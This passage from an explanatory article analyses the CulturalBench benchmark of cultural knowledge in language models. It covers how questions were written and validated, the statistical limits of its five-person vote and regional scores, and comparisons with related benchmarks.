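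Pooled scores show that newer models are clearly more accurate than the 2023 models about customs outside the United States. With thinking, Qwen3-32B got about 33 questions wrong per run. Even if every error was on one of the 126 questions about other countries, it must have answered at least 73% of those correctly. The same calculation gives at least 69% for DeepSeek-V3.2 and 62% for o4-mini-high. RoBERTa-base, the best of the 2023 models on these questions, answered 57% correctly. The pooled scores don't show whether newer models still choose the American custom when a question names no country, because Ye and colleagues did not report results separately for the 31 underspecified questions.

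## How were CulturalBench's questions written?

Many people wrote CulturalBench's questions from experience of their own cultures, with help from language models, whereas FORK's customs came from one researcher's reading. In *CulturalTeaming*, Chiu, Jiang and colleagues (2024) describe the system they built for this and a pilot in which students used it to write the first version of the benchmark. The system's name refers to red-teaming, the practice of trying to make a model fail in order to find its weaknesses.

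### From a custom to a question

A question about company dinners in South Korea shows how the system works.

1. A person thinks of a custom they know from experience. Here, people hold the glass with both hands when someone older pours for them, and they look away from their elders while drinking.
2. In the version of the system with more AI help, the person describes the custom in a sentence or two, and a language model turns it into a question with four options. In the other version, the person drafts the question. In both, one option should be right for the culture and three should suit other cultures, such as that of the United States. A screenshot shows a draft about how to receive a drink from an older person at a Korean company dinner. The right option is to hold the glass with both hands and look away.
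3. GPT-3.5-turbo, an OpenAI model, answers the question. The system also shows its confidence, which is the probability it gave to the option it chose. On this draft it chose the right option with 99.54% confidence.
4. The person revises the question and tries again, as often as they like. The pilot dataset contains a question on the same custom, probably a later form of this draft. The right answer is now just to look away from elders while drinking. Holding the glass with both hands has become a wrong option, because in this version a younger person is pouring. GPT-3.5-turbo chose it.
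5. The person records the right answer and the reason for it. They also rate how common the custom is and how hard the question would be for people who live there. The writer of this question gave 4 out of 5 for commonness and 2 out of 5 for difficulty.

The revised question is harder because one wrong option is nearly right. A model that knows the custom of using both hands can still fail by overlooking who pours. Chiu and colleagues found that the hardest questions in the pilot often required this kind of careful reasoning as well as cultural knowledge. Another of these questions asked what counts as vegetarian in India and offered three definitions and "All of the above". Only GPT-4 chose the right answer, "All of the above".

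### The revision strategies

The system offered seven strategies for making a question harder. In the version with more AI help, GPT-4 also suggested how to apply them to the question.

| Strategy | Example from the instructions |
|---|---|
| Negate the question | "What is the possible reason" becomes "What is likely not to be the reason" |
| Make a person or thing more specific | "child" becomes "naughty child" |
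| Swap a person or thing for a similar one | "teacher" becomes "tutor" |
| Change a quantifier | "often" becomes "sometimes" |
| Set the question in everyday life | A question about what food Japanese people like becomes one about a common lunch for high-school students |
| Use a synonym or a related idea in an option | In a job interview, asking about marital status becomes asking about willingness to have a baby |
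| Use American customs as distractors | The options for when young Germans start drinking include 21, the legal age in the United States |

Some of these strategies require more cultural knowledge than others. Saying what Japanese high-school students eat for lunch takes more knowledge of Japan than naming a popular food there. Negating a question mostly tests whether the model handles the word "not". One CulturalBench question reads "What is not an uncommon aspect in Nigeria?", and a model that misreads the double negative may get it wrong regardless of its knowledge of Nigeria.

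The American distractors come closest to FORK's design. If a model answers 21 for Germany, it may be applying an American rule. But CulturalBench's public files do not mark which wrong options are American, so its scores do not separate this mistake from any other.

### The pilot

The pilot took place in one-hour workshops with 46 students from a university class on natural language processing, who received course credit. Almost all were aged 18 to 24, and 30 had lived for at least a year in a country other than the United States. The others presumably relied on what they knew from their families and communities, or wrote about American customs.

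The writers produced 252 questions on 34 cultures. About a third concerned Chinese culture, a label that also covered Chinese Americans, and 15% concerned Indian culture. The researchers checked that each question had the right format and specified a culture, but each question's writer alone decided which answer was correct.

Writers did not always fool GPT-3.5-turbo, and the researchers kept the questions it answered correctly. For example, it correctly answered that children in Turkey typically leave home when they find a spouse. It got 100 of the 252 final questions right (39.7%). Of the nine models tested, GPT-4-turbo did best, with 72.2%, and Mistral 7B did worst, with 37.7%.

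The researchers also checked whether revising questions to make them harder for one model made them harder for others, using the questions that people wrote with less AI help. By the tenth revision, GPT-3.5-turbo's accuracy had fallen from 48.91% to 37.5%, and GPT-4-turbo's from 60.87% to 50.00%. They concluded that revising against a single model was enough to produce questions that challenge most models. Because GPT-4-turbo's accuracy fell relatively little, they suggested including stronger models in the revision process in future.

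The fall in accuracy does not show how much harder revision made any given question, because the questions that reached a tenth revision may have been unusual from the start. People with less AI help wrote only 113 questions, and the only total up to 113 that fits the starting figures is 92, with 45 and 56 correct. No whole number out of 92 gives the 37.5% reported at the tenth revision, so the tenth-revision figures must cover a different set of questions, presumably those that people revised that often. There were probably few of these, since this group averaged three revisions per question.

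### More AI help or less

The researchers randomly assigned participants to the two versions of the system. They compared 12 people who had less AI help with 15 who had more.

| Measure | Less AI help (12 people) | More AI help (15 people) | Reported significance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to write the first draft | 183 seconds | 162 seconds | Not significant |
| Time spent revising each question | 96 seconds | 248 seconds | p = 0.1 |
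| Revisions per question | 3.0 | 10.2 | p = 0.1 |
| Share of questions that fooled GPT-3.5-turbo | 76% | 68% | Not significant |
| Rating of how well the system fostered creativity (1 to 5) | 3.58 | 4.19 | p = 0.05 |

AI help did not noticeably speed up the first draft, but it seems to have kept people revising a question when they might otherwise have started a new one. Chiu and colleagues also report that people with more AI help wrote 15.7% more hard questions, meaning those hardly any of the nine models got right (p = 0.05).

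That is weak evidence that AI help makes for better test questions. The comparison involved only 27 people and many measures, and a significance threshold of 0.1 is looser than the usual 0.05. People with more help received both an AI-written draft and AI-written hints, so the study can't separate the effects of the two. Questions written with more help were no harder for the best models. GPT-4-turbo scored 71.7% on questions written with less help and 72.7% on those written with more. The difference was larger for some weaker models, such as Mistral Large, which scored 62.8% with less help and 52.5% with more.

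### Three versions of the benchmark

CulturalBench has grown twice since the pilot.

| Version | Questions | Coverage | Who decided the right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2024 | 252 | 34 cultures | The writer |
| October 2024 | 1,227 | 45 countries and regions | Five checkers per question |
| 2025, published at the ACL conference | 1,696 | 45 countries and regions | Five checkers per question |

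In February 2025, Chiu and colleagues' dataset on Hugging Face still held 1,227 questions and had not changed for about four months. In May 2025, their public leaderboard still used the set they had first uploaded eight months earlier. The ACL paper, with its 1,696 questions, came out in July 2025.

Ye and colleagues' 2026 study very probably used the smaller October 2024 version of CulturalBench, although the larger version had already appeared. Its scores of 89.16% and 81.26% match 1,094 and 997 correct answers out of 1,227, and no number of correct answers over three runs of 1,696 questions would give either percentage.

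Scores on different versions are not comparable, because the questions differ. Suppose the 2025 version kept all 1,227 earlier questions and added 469. A model that got 85% of the old questions and 70% of the new ones right would score 85% on the earlier version and 81% on the 2025 version. The pilot differs even more from later versions, since only the writer of each question had confirmed its answer and a third of the questions were about one culture. GPT-4-turbo's 72.2% on the pilot is therefore not a valid baseline for measuring how much later models have improved.

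### Customs from memory

Asking people to recall customs has advantages over other ways of building a benchmark. Chiu and colleagues point out that web pages and news articles can give an outdated or skewed picture of a culture, and that questions generated by a language model may repeat the biases the benchmark is supposed to measure.

People can also supply details that a researcher would be unlikely to put on a list of topics. One pilot question asks what is common after a death in a Romanian community, and the answer is to eat a special spongy cake. The question's writer explained, "I've never been to a Romanian funeral without one". Another question asks which age is important for a career in China. The answer is 35, because companies often won't hire anyone older who is new to the industry.

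This freedom makes coverage uneven. Writers may return to the same few customs and leave out whole areas of life. For example, CulturalBench contains two almost identical questions about how Malaysians give and receive things respectfully. *CulturALL* (2026), a later benchmark, is designed to combine both approaches. Its annotators also draw on their own experience, but they receive a detailed list of topics with examples. Its creators add material from existing benchmarks and from Xiaohongshu, a Chinese social media platform.

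### Selection by contrast with the United States

CulturalTeaming did not give writers a list of topics, but its instructions steered them toward differences from US culture. The instructions included the question "What makes your culture so different from US mainstream culture?" and suggested thinking of moments of culture shock in the United States or things that would surprise Americans.

Customs that a country shares with the United States were therefore unlikely to be included, however important they are locally. If the later writers had similar instructions, a score on CulturalBench's Korean questions mostly reflects a model's knowledge of how Korean life differs from American life, and is a poor measure of its knowledge of Korean life as a whole.

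The contrast also affects the wrong options. Wrong options based on American customs are hard for a model that tends to give American answers, but they can make a question easier for one that has learned to avoid them. One CulturalBench question asks when families in Iran gather for Nowruz, the Persian new year, and July 4th is among the wrong options. A model can rule it out without knowing anything about Iran. Such options also don't test whether a model confuses neighbouring cultures. For that, a question about Thailand would need wrong options that are customary in Vietnam or Malaysia.

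The instructions make little sense for someone writing about mainstream American culture. Only 16 of the pilot's questions were about American culture. The nine models averaged 70% on these, compared with 53% on the whole set. The models may have had more knowledge of the United States. The American questions may also have been easier because the writers had no foreign custom to contrast with. With so few questions, the gap could also be partly chance.

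### Selection by model failure

Writers were also trying to find questions that GPT-3.5-turbo would get wrong. If it answered a question correctly, the writer had a reason to change the question or try another custom. The pilot therefore probably contains too few of the customs that GPT-3.5-turbo knew well, so the model's 39.7% score doesn't estimate the share of customs it knew, even if the answer key is perfectly accurate. The score is also hard to compare with those of the other eight models, because the writers had not tuned the questions against them.

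The effect may be weaker for newer models, because the questions target the weak points of a model from early 2024, and later models may not share them. Also, not every question in the larger versions had to be difficult; one, for example, asks which language people mainly speak in Japan.

A model can also answer wrongly for reasons other than missing knowledge. The pilot included a question about how many tests people must pass to get a driving licence in China. Yi, a model trained on Chinese and English, answered "two" when the researchers asked in English. When they asked in Chinese, it correctly answered "four" and described each test. This is a single example, but it shows how a writer could get a wrong answer from a model about a fact the model had learned.

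CulturalBench's questions are therefore far from a random sample of what people in each place know. A model that gets 80% of the questions about India right may know far more than 80% of ordinary Indian customs, which the writers had less reason to include.

### Another approach: Culture Cartography

In *Culture Cartography*, Ziems, Held and colleagues (2025) look for knowledge that matters to people within a culture and that models lack, without asking people to contrast their culture with the United States. A language model starts from a broad topic, such as gifts, and suggests questions and answers. Their tool highlights answers in which the model has little confidence. People can edit, delete or replace any suggestion, and the model's next suggestions build on their changes.

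In Ziems and colleagues' main example, the model proposes a question about Christmas gifts in Indonesia. The annotator is a Muslim from Java, so she changes it to one about gifts for Eid al-Fitr in Javanese culture. The model then suggests answers to the new question. They see this control as the key difference from CulturalBench, whose writers used a linear chat and could not steer the model's choice of topics as they went.

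The researchers tried the method with 19 people from Indonesia and 9 from Nigeria. For comparison, the same people also answered questions they could not change. The researchers then asked models to list 100 answers to each question and used GPT-4o to judge whether the lists included the answers people had written.

| Share of people's answers that the model listed | Fixed questions | Questions people could steer |
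|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1, Indonesia | 91% | 85% |
| DeepSeek R1, Nigeria | 92% | 82% |
| GPT-4o, Indonesia | 75% | 66% |
| GPT-4o, Nigeria | 83% | 70% |

Letting people steer uncovered more that the models missed, such as *baseprah*, a communal meal in Borneo at which people of different social status eat together. But a model may also miss an answer because few other people would give it. The agreement figures that Ziems and colleagues report cover people's ratings of the AI's answers, not the answers people wrote themselves. CulturalBench's five-person vote gives some protection against answers that only one person would accept.

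Web search did not help GPT-4o find the missing answers. Its score for Nigeria fell from 69.7% to 54.8% when it could search, while the smaller fall for Indonesia was not significant. With search, it correctly answered 95.5% of CulturalBench's Nigerian questions and 84.6% of its Indonesian ones. Ziems and colleagues conclude that their method finds knowledge that is hard to find online, which may be true. However, the comparison with CulturalBench exaggerates the difference, because choosing among four options is easier than producing a particular answer without them.

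The researchers also trained Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, on the new data and tested it on CulturalBench. Its best scores rose by 18.2 percentage points on the 22 Nigerian questions and 19.2 on the 26 Indonesian ones, which is four and five more correct answers. Training on the answers to fixed questions produced the same best score for Indonesia, so CulturalBench provides little evidence that a model learns more from one kind of data than the other.

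## Does agreement by four of five people make an answer correct?

CulturalBench counts an option as correct if at least four of five people from the relevant place select it. This check is stricter than the one in FORK, which apparently removed no disputed questions. But five people is a small sample, and they can agree on an answer that is wrong or that many others from the same place would reject.

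### How the check worked

Chiu and colleagues had five Prolific participants check each question, selected by nationality and main place of residence before the age of 18. These criteria exclude citizens who grew up elsewhere, but still allow people who left at 18, who may know the country's school customs much better than its office customs.

Checkers could select more than one option, which helps when a place has several customs. For example, CulturalBench accepts both a firm handshake and three kisses on the cheeks as ways that Lebanese people greet each other. If each checker could have chosen only one, the votes might have split, with neither greeting reaching four.

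Checkers could also answer that they didn't know the custom or that the question was unanswerable. This gave them an alternative to guessing, but it made questions about little-known customs likely to fail. If two of the five checkers say they don't know a custom, no option can get four votes, even if the other three agree.

A national panel is poorly suited to judging the customs of a smaller group, so Chiu and colleagues ran a second round of checks with people from particular groups within the United States and the United Kingdom. This helped with only a small part of the benchmark, because fewer than a tenth of the questions in the October 2024 version were about those two countries.

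About half of the questions failed. Checkers reviewed 2,486 questions for the October 2024 version, and 1,227 (49%) passed. For the 2025 version, they reviewed more than 3,000, and 1,696 (at most 57%) passed.

### Which customs a national vote removes

Some of the rejected questions were presumably ambiguous, badly worded or wrong. Others may have described real customs that vary by region, generation or religion, or that few people know about. The public data for the October 2024 version contain only questions that passed, without vote counts, so outsiders can't tell how many rejected questions were of each kind.

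*Common to Whom?* (2026), a study of India, suggests how much a national vote might remove. It compared answers to 515 questions about everyday life across five regions. People often lacked a consensus even within a region. They reached one on only 276 questions (53.6%) in the east and 354 (68.7%) in the west, the most united region. All five regions had an internal consensus on 132 questions, but they agreed with each other on only 52 of these (39.4%).

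Of the 515 questions, 52 (about a tenth) had shared answers. The proportion was highest for traffic and transport (22.6%) and lowest for festivals and rituals (1.8%). It was also low for food (6.0%). One question was about games at harvest festivals. The answer in the south was *jallikattu*, in which people try to hold on to a running bull, while in central India it was flying kites.

Five people from different parts of India would be unlikely to agree on a harvest game, so a question about "Indian" harvest games would probably fail CulturalBench's check. It should fail, because it has no single national answer, but the benchmark then leaves out Indian harvest games unless someone rewrites the question to name a region. In India, a national vote would seem to remove more questions about festivals, rituals and food than about other subjects, and these are among the first things people think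 of as culture.

A regional custom can pass if people elsewhere have heard of it. The question about Yoruba greetings passed, although the Yoruba are a minority in Nigeria and the checkers only had to be Nigerian. Either most of the five were Yoruba or other Nigerians knew the custom too. Questions about customs known nationwide are therefore more likely to pass, whether or not most people practise them.

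Agreement among checkers can also favor a country's stereotypes about itself. In CulturalBench, the correct answer to a question about what type of wedding Indians typically prefer is "Lavish and large weddings". Most Indians would probably recognize this description, including many who had a small wedding or wanted one. The checkers' agreement shows that Indian weddings have this reputation, but it is weaker evidence of what people prefer.

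In *Hire Your Anthropologist!*, AlKhamissi, Xiao and colleagues (2026) critique 20 culture benchmarks, including CulturalBench. They object to treating individual annotators as representatives of a culture and to assuming consensus where people disagree. They want benchmarks to record disputes and allow for more than one truth. CulturalBench's creators already had some of the data for this, because five people had voted on every rejected question. If Indians split three to two over a custom because it differs between north and south, a well-informed model should know that it differs. CulturalBench can't test this, because it keeps only questions on which at least four of the five people agreed.

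### How much five votes can establish

Suppose that a certain share of people in a country would select an option if asked, and that the five checkers are a random sample of them. If the share is *p*, the probability that at least four of the five select the option is

5*p*⁴(1 − *p*) + *p*⁵

The first term covers exactly four votes and the second covers all five. The table compares this rule with a panel of 20 people that also requires 80% agreement.

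| Share of people who accept the option | Passes with 4 or more of 5 | Passes with 16 or more of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 19% | 1% |
| 60% | 34% | 5% |
| 70% | 53% | 24% |
| 80% | 74% | 63% |
| 90% | 92% | 96% |

The rule requires 80% agreement within the panel, but this doesn't guarantee 80% agreement in the country. An answer that only 60% of people accept passes about a third of the time, and one that 80% accept fails about a quarter of the time. A simple majority of five would pass the 60% answer 68% of the time. Although the four-of-five rule is stricter, a panel of five still can't reliably separate widely shared customs from moderately common ones. A panel of 20 does so much better.

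The number of weakly supported answers that passed depends on which questions were submitted. For example, if the share of people who accept each submitted answer were spread evenly between a third and 100%, about half of the questions would pass, as happened with the October 2024 version. Of those, about a quarter would have answers that fewer than 70% of people accept, and about one in twenty would have answers that most people reject. The real spread is unknown. If many questions failed because of bad wording, and the rest described nearly universal customs, the answers that passed would be more reliable than in this example.

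The checkers were also not a random sample. Young people and students were overrepresented, and all the checkers could read English and did paid studies online. AlKhamissi and colleagues consider CulturalBench one of the benchmarks skewed towards Western, male, urban and digitally literate people. They attribute this mostly to sources such as Reddit and Wikipedia. That explanation doesn't fit CulturalBench, because its writers drew on their own experience and its checkers came from each place. But recruiting people online could still favor city dwellers and the digitally literate.

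A panel's skew can matter more than its small size. Suppose a country has equal numbers of younger and older people, and 90% of the younger and 50% of the older accept an answer. Nationally, 70% accept it, so at least four of five randomly chosen people would accept it 53% of the time. With five younger people, that would happen 92% of the time. If the two groups' rates were swapped, the national rate would still be 70%, but the answer would pass the younger panel only 19% of the time. Recruiting more young people would not fix this, because a larger panel would only measure young people's views more precisely.

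### The human score of 92.4%

Chiu and colleagues reported human accuracy of 92.6% on the earlier version and 92.4% on the 2025 version, and compared these figures with models' scores. The human figures probably come from the same votes that decided the correct answers. An independent figure would have required another group of people from all 45 countries and regions.

If agreement by four of five people makes an answer correct, the filter guarantees the checkers a high score. Every question in the benchmark has an answer that at least four of its five checkers chose, so on questions with one correct answer their average accuracy can't be below 80%, however little their compatriots agree with them. An average of 92.4% would mean that all five agreed on 62% of those questions and four agreed on the other 38%.

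The score would also overestimate how well other people from the same places would do. Suppose every submitted question had an answer that 70% of local people accept. About half the questions would pass, because their panels happened to include more people who accepted the answer. On these questions the checkers would average 86%, but five new people would average only 70%.

| Share of people who accept the answer | Checkers' accuracy on questions that pass |
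|---|---|
| 60% | 85% |
| 70% | 86% |
| 80% | 89% |
| 90% | 93% |

By the same calculation, if the checkers scored 92.4% on the questions that passed, new people from the same pool would score at most about 89% on them. They would score lower if some answers were more widely accepted than others. For example, if everyone accepted the answers to 44% of these questions and 70% of people accepted each of the other answers, the checkers would still score 92.4%, but new people would score 83%.

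Models may therefore be closer to people than the reported scores suggest. DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 89.16% in Ye and colleagues' study, more than three points below the reported human accuracy, but a new group of local people might score no higher than the model.

The human score of 92.4% also comes from many people who each answered questions about their own country or region, whereas a model answers questions about all 45. A typical person taking the whole test would presumably score lower, since someone from Peru would probably do much worse on questions about Nepal. The 92.4% is closer to an estimate of how often locals agree with the answer key, and it is probably too high.

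Chiu and colleagues compare the human checkers' score with models' scores on CulturalBench-Hard, where a model judges each option separately. The checkers chose from a list, so they could compare the options. This difference in the task may explain part of the gap between people and models.

### Errors and duplicates that passed

There appears to be no published audit of CulturalBench's answers, but three of the first 25 questions in the public data for the October 2024 version have doubtful answer keys.

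| Question | Gold answer | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| "What is not an uncommon aspect in Nigeria?" | "Celebrating Thanksgiving" | "Not uncommon" means common, yet the key rejects an emphasis on community |
| What is a traditional greeting between old schoolmates in Egypt? (shortened) | "El salam aliko" | The key rejects "Greetings of peace upon you", which has essentially the same meaning |
| At what ages do people in Iran become obliged to practise Islam? (reworded) | "Girls at 9 and boys at 16" | The usual ages in Shia law are 9 and 15, counted in lunar years |

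The Nigerian question probably passed because at least four checkers took the double negative to mean "uncommon". They may all have known Nigerian customs well. A model that misreads the question as they did therefore scores better on it than one that reads it correctly and chooses the emphasis on community. Many Nigerian churches hold thanksgiving services, so the gold answer could be true even on the literal reading, but then the emphasis on community should also be correct.

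The Egyptian answer key also conflicts with one for Morocco, in which saying "peace be upon you" is the correct way to greet people on the street. In the Iranian question, the gold answer is the closest of the four options to the usual rule, so a checker choosing from the list would naturally select it. A model that has to judge that answer without seeing the other options, as in CulturalBench-Hard, could reject it because the age for boys is 15.

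Three doubtful answers in 25 is 12%, but 25 questions are too few for a reliable error rate, and the first entries in a file may not be typical. Another reader might defend one or two of these answers. A proper audit would need a random sample and new checkers from each place, who would preferably explain their choices.

The vote does not remove duplicates either, because people vote on each question separately. The two Malaysian questions mentioned earlier both passed, although they have the same answer (use the right hand or both hands). That version averages 27 questions per country or region, so a fact that appears twice could decide about 7% of a country's score.

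Requiring four of five people to agree also doesn't remove questions that are too easy. The question about Japan's main language offers Japanese, English, Spanish and French as answers. Any five Japanese people would agree on the answer, and so would almost anyone else. People agree most on facts like this, so the filter tends to keep questions about them and remove harder ones about customs that people dispute or that only some people know.

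### Evidence from other benchmarks

Research on general commonsense benchmarks also suggests that a majority can approve doubtful answers. In *Plausibly Problematic Questions in Multiple-Choice Benchmarks for Commonsense Reasoning*, Palta, Wiegreffe and colleagues (2024) examined 125 questions from CommonsenseQA and 125 from Social IQa, a benchmark about social situations. As mentioned earlier, they found that the gold answer was often not the most plausible one. Social IQa is more similar to CulturalBench because a majority vote of five people decided its gold answers.

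Each rater saw only one option per question and scored it from 1 (impossible) to 5 (very likely). In one Social IQa question, Ash has redeemed themselves by retaking a test they had failed, and the options for how Ash will feel are relieved, accomplished and proud. "Proud" got the highest average rating, 4.8, but it was not the gold answer. The highest-rated option differed from the gold answer in 28 of the 125 questions from each benchmark (22.4%).

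That figure probably overstates the number of wrong answers. Each average came from only five ratings, so chance could reverse the order of two similar options. When Palta and colleagues showed new people all the options together, the majority choice matched the gold answer on more than 87% of the questions. People who see the same list tend to choose the same option, even when another option seems more plausible on its own. Repeating CulturalBench's vote might confirm most of its answers without showing whether they are the best ones.

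CulturalBench requires four votes instead of Social IQa's three, and its checkers, unlike Social IQa's, could mark a question as unanswerable, which is close to something Palta and colleagues recommend. Its error rate may therefore be lower. But the raters in their study were all in the United States and judged questions that were not specifically about foreign customs, so the study can't provide an estimate of CulturalBench's error rate.

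A few doubtful questions can affect a ranking. On the Social IQa sample, a small model called Yi 9B scored 87.0% and GPT-4 scored 81.7%, a gap of six questions out of 115. Five of those six came from the 26 questions whose gold answer was not the one people had rated most plausible. On the other 89 questions, the two models were one answer apart. Gaps of a few points between the best models on CulturalBench could have a similar cause.

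## Which regions does CulturalBench cover, and can it rank them?

CulturalBench covers 45 countries and regions on every inhabited continent, but its scores are a poor basis for ranking how well models know each one's customs. Many of its regional groups are small, and their questions differ in topic and difficulty. The largest gap that Chiu and colleagues report, between North America and the Middle East, is too wide to be chance on CulturalBench-Hard, but for GPT-4o it disappears on CulturalBench-Easy.

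### The groups

The October 2024 version sorts its questions into 11 groups.

| Group | Countries and regions | Questions | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| East Asia | China, Hong Kong, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan | 211 | ±7 |
| Southeast Asia | Indonesia, Malaysia, Philippines, Singapore, Thailand, Vietnam | 159 | ±8 |
| South America | Argentina, Brazil, Chile, Mexico, Peru | 150 | ±8 |
| Africa | Egypt, Morocco, Nigeria, South Africa, Zimbabwe | 134 | ±8 |
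| Middle East | Iran, Israel, Lebanon, Saudi Arabia, Turkey | 127 | ±9 |
| East Europe | Czech Republic, Poland, Romania, Russia, Ukraine | 115 | ±9 |
| South Asia | Bangladesh, India, Nepal, Pakistan | 106 | ±9 |
| West Europe | France, Germany, Netherlands, United Kingdom | 96 | ±10 |
| South Europe | Italy, Spain | 76 | ±11 |
| North America | Canada, United States | 27 | ±18 |
| Oceania | Australia, New Zealand | 26 | ±19 |

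The margin of error is the 95% margin, in percentage points, for a model that scores 60%. This assumes that each group's questions are a random sample of those that people could have written about the region.

The 2025 version has 14 groups, partly because it divides Africa. Nigeria alone makes up West Africa, the smallest group, with 34 questions. South Africa and Zimbabwe form another group. East Asia is still the largest, with 243 questions, but it grew by only 15%, while North America doubled to 54 questions (19 on Canada and 35 on the United States).

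Some of the region labels are misleading. Chiu and colleagues count Mexico under South America, so the North American score covers only two rich, mostly English-speaking countries. The Middle East group combines places where most people speak Persian, Hebrew, Arabic or Turkish, and where religious customs differ greatly. A low score for the group could come from one or two of its countries.

The mix of regions also affects a model's overall score, because every question counts equally. In the October 2024 version, South Asia has 9% of the questions, although almost a quarter of the world's people live in the four countries included. East Asia has 17%. No Nordic, Caribbean or Central Asian country appears.

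### The 17 topics

Chiu and colleagues used GPT-4o to assign the questions to 17 topics, ranging from food preferences and greetings to religion and the workplace. These labels don't affect scoring, but they show how unevenly the topics are spread. Food accounts for 38.9% of the questions about Italy, and religion for 23.8% of those about Israel.

The exact shares depend partly on how GPT-4o categorized the questions. One Korean question asks what is common practice with drinks and paying at a meal, and the answer is that younger people pour for their elders and the elders pay. That question could reasonably go under food or etiquette.

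A large share of the Italian questions are about food. If the writers chose their own topics, as they did in the pilot, this may reflect what they found distinctive about Italy or what they expected a model to get wrong.

### How wide are the gaps between regions?

On CulturalBench-Hard, where a model must judge all four options correctly, the models that Chiu and colleagues tested averaged 57.9% for North America and 37.8% for the Middle East. They also did poorly on North Africa and South America.

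The researchers suggest that training data and the way annotators were recruited explain these differences, but they tested neither explanation. Training data could well matter, since it presumably includes far more about daily life in the United States than in Lebanon. That explanation fits South America less well, because Spanish and Portuguese are among the most common languages on the web. Testing it would require comparing each country's score with the amount of text about that country in a model's training data, which most developers do not publish.

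Before looking for a cause, it is worth checking how much of the difference could be chance. The following table does this for GPT-4o.

| Group | GPT-4o on CulturalBench-Hard | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| West Africa (Nigeria) | 73.5% | 59% to 88% |
| North America | 71.9% | 60% to 84% |
| Middle East | 49.1% | 40% to 58% |

The interval for the Middle East assumes 127 questions, as in the October 2024 version, and would be narrower if there were more. The interval for North America uses 57 questions instead of 54, because the published scores correspond to whole numbers of correct answers out of 57 but not out of 54. The reason for the discrepancy is unclear, but three questions make little difference to the interval.

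GPT-4o's scores for North America and the Middle East clearly differ, but the size of the gap is uncertain: it is 22.8 points, with a confidence interval of roughly 8 to 37 points. The West Africa score is much weaker evidence. GPT-4o got 25 of the 34 Nigerian questions right, and four fewer correct answers would have lowered its score to about 62%, close to 61.5%, the best overall score of any model on CulturalBench-Hard. Nigeria could be one of the countries GPT-4o knows best, or GPT-4o could know it about as well as it knows most countries.

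Averaging over many models does not solve this problem. The models all answered the same questions, so if the North American questions happen to be easy, every model scores higher on that region. Averaging gives a more precise estimate of how models in general do on these questions, but not of how they would do on other questions about the same region.

Picking out the highest and lowest groups also makes the differences look larger. Suppose a model would get 60% of the questions right in each of the 14 regions. With 121 questions per region, which is the average, its highest and lowest scores would still typically be about 15 points apart by chance. With 45 countries and 38 questions each, the gap would typically be about 35 points. A list of the best-known and least-known countries could therefore show large gaps even if the model knew them all equally well.

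GPT-4o's 22.8-point gap is wider than chance would typically produce among 14 groups, but chance may account for part of it. The gap's p-value of about 0.003 is convincing for a comparison chosen in advance, but it would not pass a Bonferroni correction for all 91 possible pairs of groups. Someone who already expected models to know North America better can therefore trust the gap more than someone who searched the table for the widest one.

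For a gap as small as 10 points between two regions to be just significant, each region would need about 185 questions, and only East Asia had that many in October 2024. A newer benchmark, *CultureForest* (2026), has 5,378 items on 53 countries and regions, or about 100 for each. It reports the gap between the highest- and lowest-scoring regions, as well as the standard deviation across regions, which is less affected by the two extreme scores.

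### The order changes with the format and the model

On CulturalBench-Easy, where a model picks one of four options, GPT-4o scored 86.0% for North America and 86.6% for the Middle East. The two versions contain the same questions, so if GPT-4o knew much less about the Middle East, it should have done worse there on both.

Two explanations seem plausible. The first is that the easier format hides a real gap in knowledge. As the question about Nowruz shows, a model can sometimes find the right option by ruling out absurd ones. If the Middle Eastern questions have many wrong options that are easy to rule out, a model could score well on them while knowing little, and CulturalBench-Hard would be the better measure of its knowledge.

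The second explanation is that the harder format adds difficulties that are unrelated to the region but affect the Middle Eastern questions more. Chiu and colleagues found that models often struggle with questions that have several correct answers. If such questions are more common for the Middle East, models would score lower on that region in CulturalBench-Hard even if they knew it well.

The first 25 questions in the public data hint at this. Three have two correct answers. One is about eating in India, and the other two are about the Middle East: how Lebanese people greet each other, and when Iranians use *taarof*, a form of ritual politeness. To get credit for the Iranian question, a model must accept both offering food repeatedly without meaning it and insisting on paying in a restaurant. Twenty-five questions are far too few to settle this, but anyone with the data could count the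 multi-mode questions in each region and compare scores on the rest.

The ranking also depends on the model, which the average over all models hides. On CulturalBench-Hard, OpenAI's o1 scored 57.9% for North America and 70.8% for East Asia. It answered 33 of the 57 North American questions correctly, compared with 41 for GPT-4o, also from OpenAI. With so few North American questions, o1's 12.9-point difference in favor of East Asia is not quite significant on its own (the confidence interval runs from about −1 to +27), but it doesn't support the idea that models know North America best.

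### The questions are not matched

Confidence intervals account only for chance. A larger problem for any ranking is that each region has its own questions, written by different people. *Conceptual Cultural Index* (2026), which proposes a measure of how specific a sentence is to one culture, makes the related criticism that overall accuracy on CulturalBench and similar benchmarks mixes the difficulty of culture-specific content with errors in general knowledge.

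Differences in topic alone could produce a sizeable gap between countries' scores. Suppose a model gets 70% of food questions right in every country, 40% of religion questions and 55% of everything else. In a country where 40% of the questions are about food and none are about religion, it would score 61%. In a country with 10% on food and 24% on religion, it would score 53%, eight points lower, even though its accuracy on each topic is the same in both countries.

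Researchers could in principle correct for this by comparing food questions only with food questions and religion questions only with religion questions, but CulturalBench is too small. Its 1,696 questions, divided among 14 groups and 17 topics, average about seven per combination. With 45 countries in place of the 14 groups, the average is about two.

Matching questions by topic would also leave differences in difficulty. One question asks which sport is among the most significant parts of UK culture, and offers football, baseball, American football and basketball. An Israeli question asks what is expected when "a person of a specific gender" reaches an age between 11 and 13, not counting either. The reader has to work out that the age is 12, that the person is therefore a girl, and that "Bar Mitzva", the ceremony for boys, is wrong. The answer is a Jewish coming-of-age ritual for women.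 The custom is not obscure, so the wording may be why a model fails this question.

The difficulty of each question might seem like something a statistical model could estimate. Zhang, Fei and colleagues (2026), in *The Masked Advantage*, do this in a study of whether models answer cultural questions better in English or in a local language. They warn that a lower score on one set of questions may only mean that the set is harder. Their method gives each model an ability *θ* and each question a difficulty *b*, and assumes that

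P(correct answer) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − b))

A model whose ability equals a question's difficulty has a 50% chance of answering it correctly. Zhang and colleagues estimate a separate ability for each type of question and each language, but they draw their conclusions by comparing results on the same questions in two languages, so the difficulty cancels out.

The method could not rank CulturalBench's regions in the same way, because each region's questions appear only in that region. If every model's ability on the Middle Eastern questions were one unit lower and those questions were one unit easier, the difference *θ* − *b* would be unchanged, and so would every predicted answer. Even with more models, researchers could not tell from the scores whether a region's questions are harder or the models know less about it.

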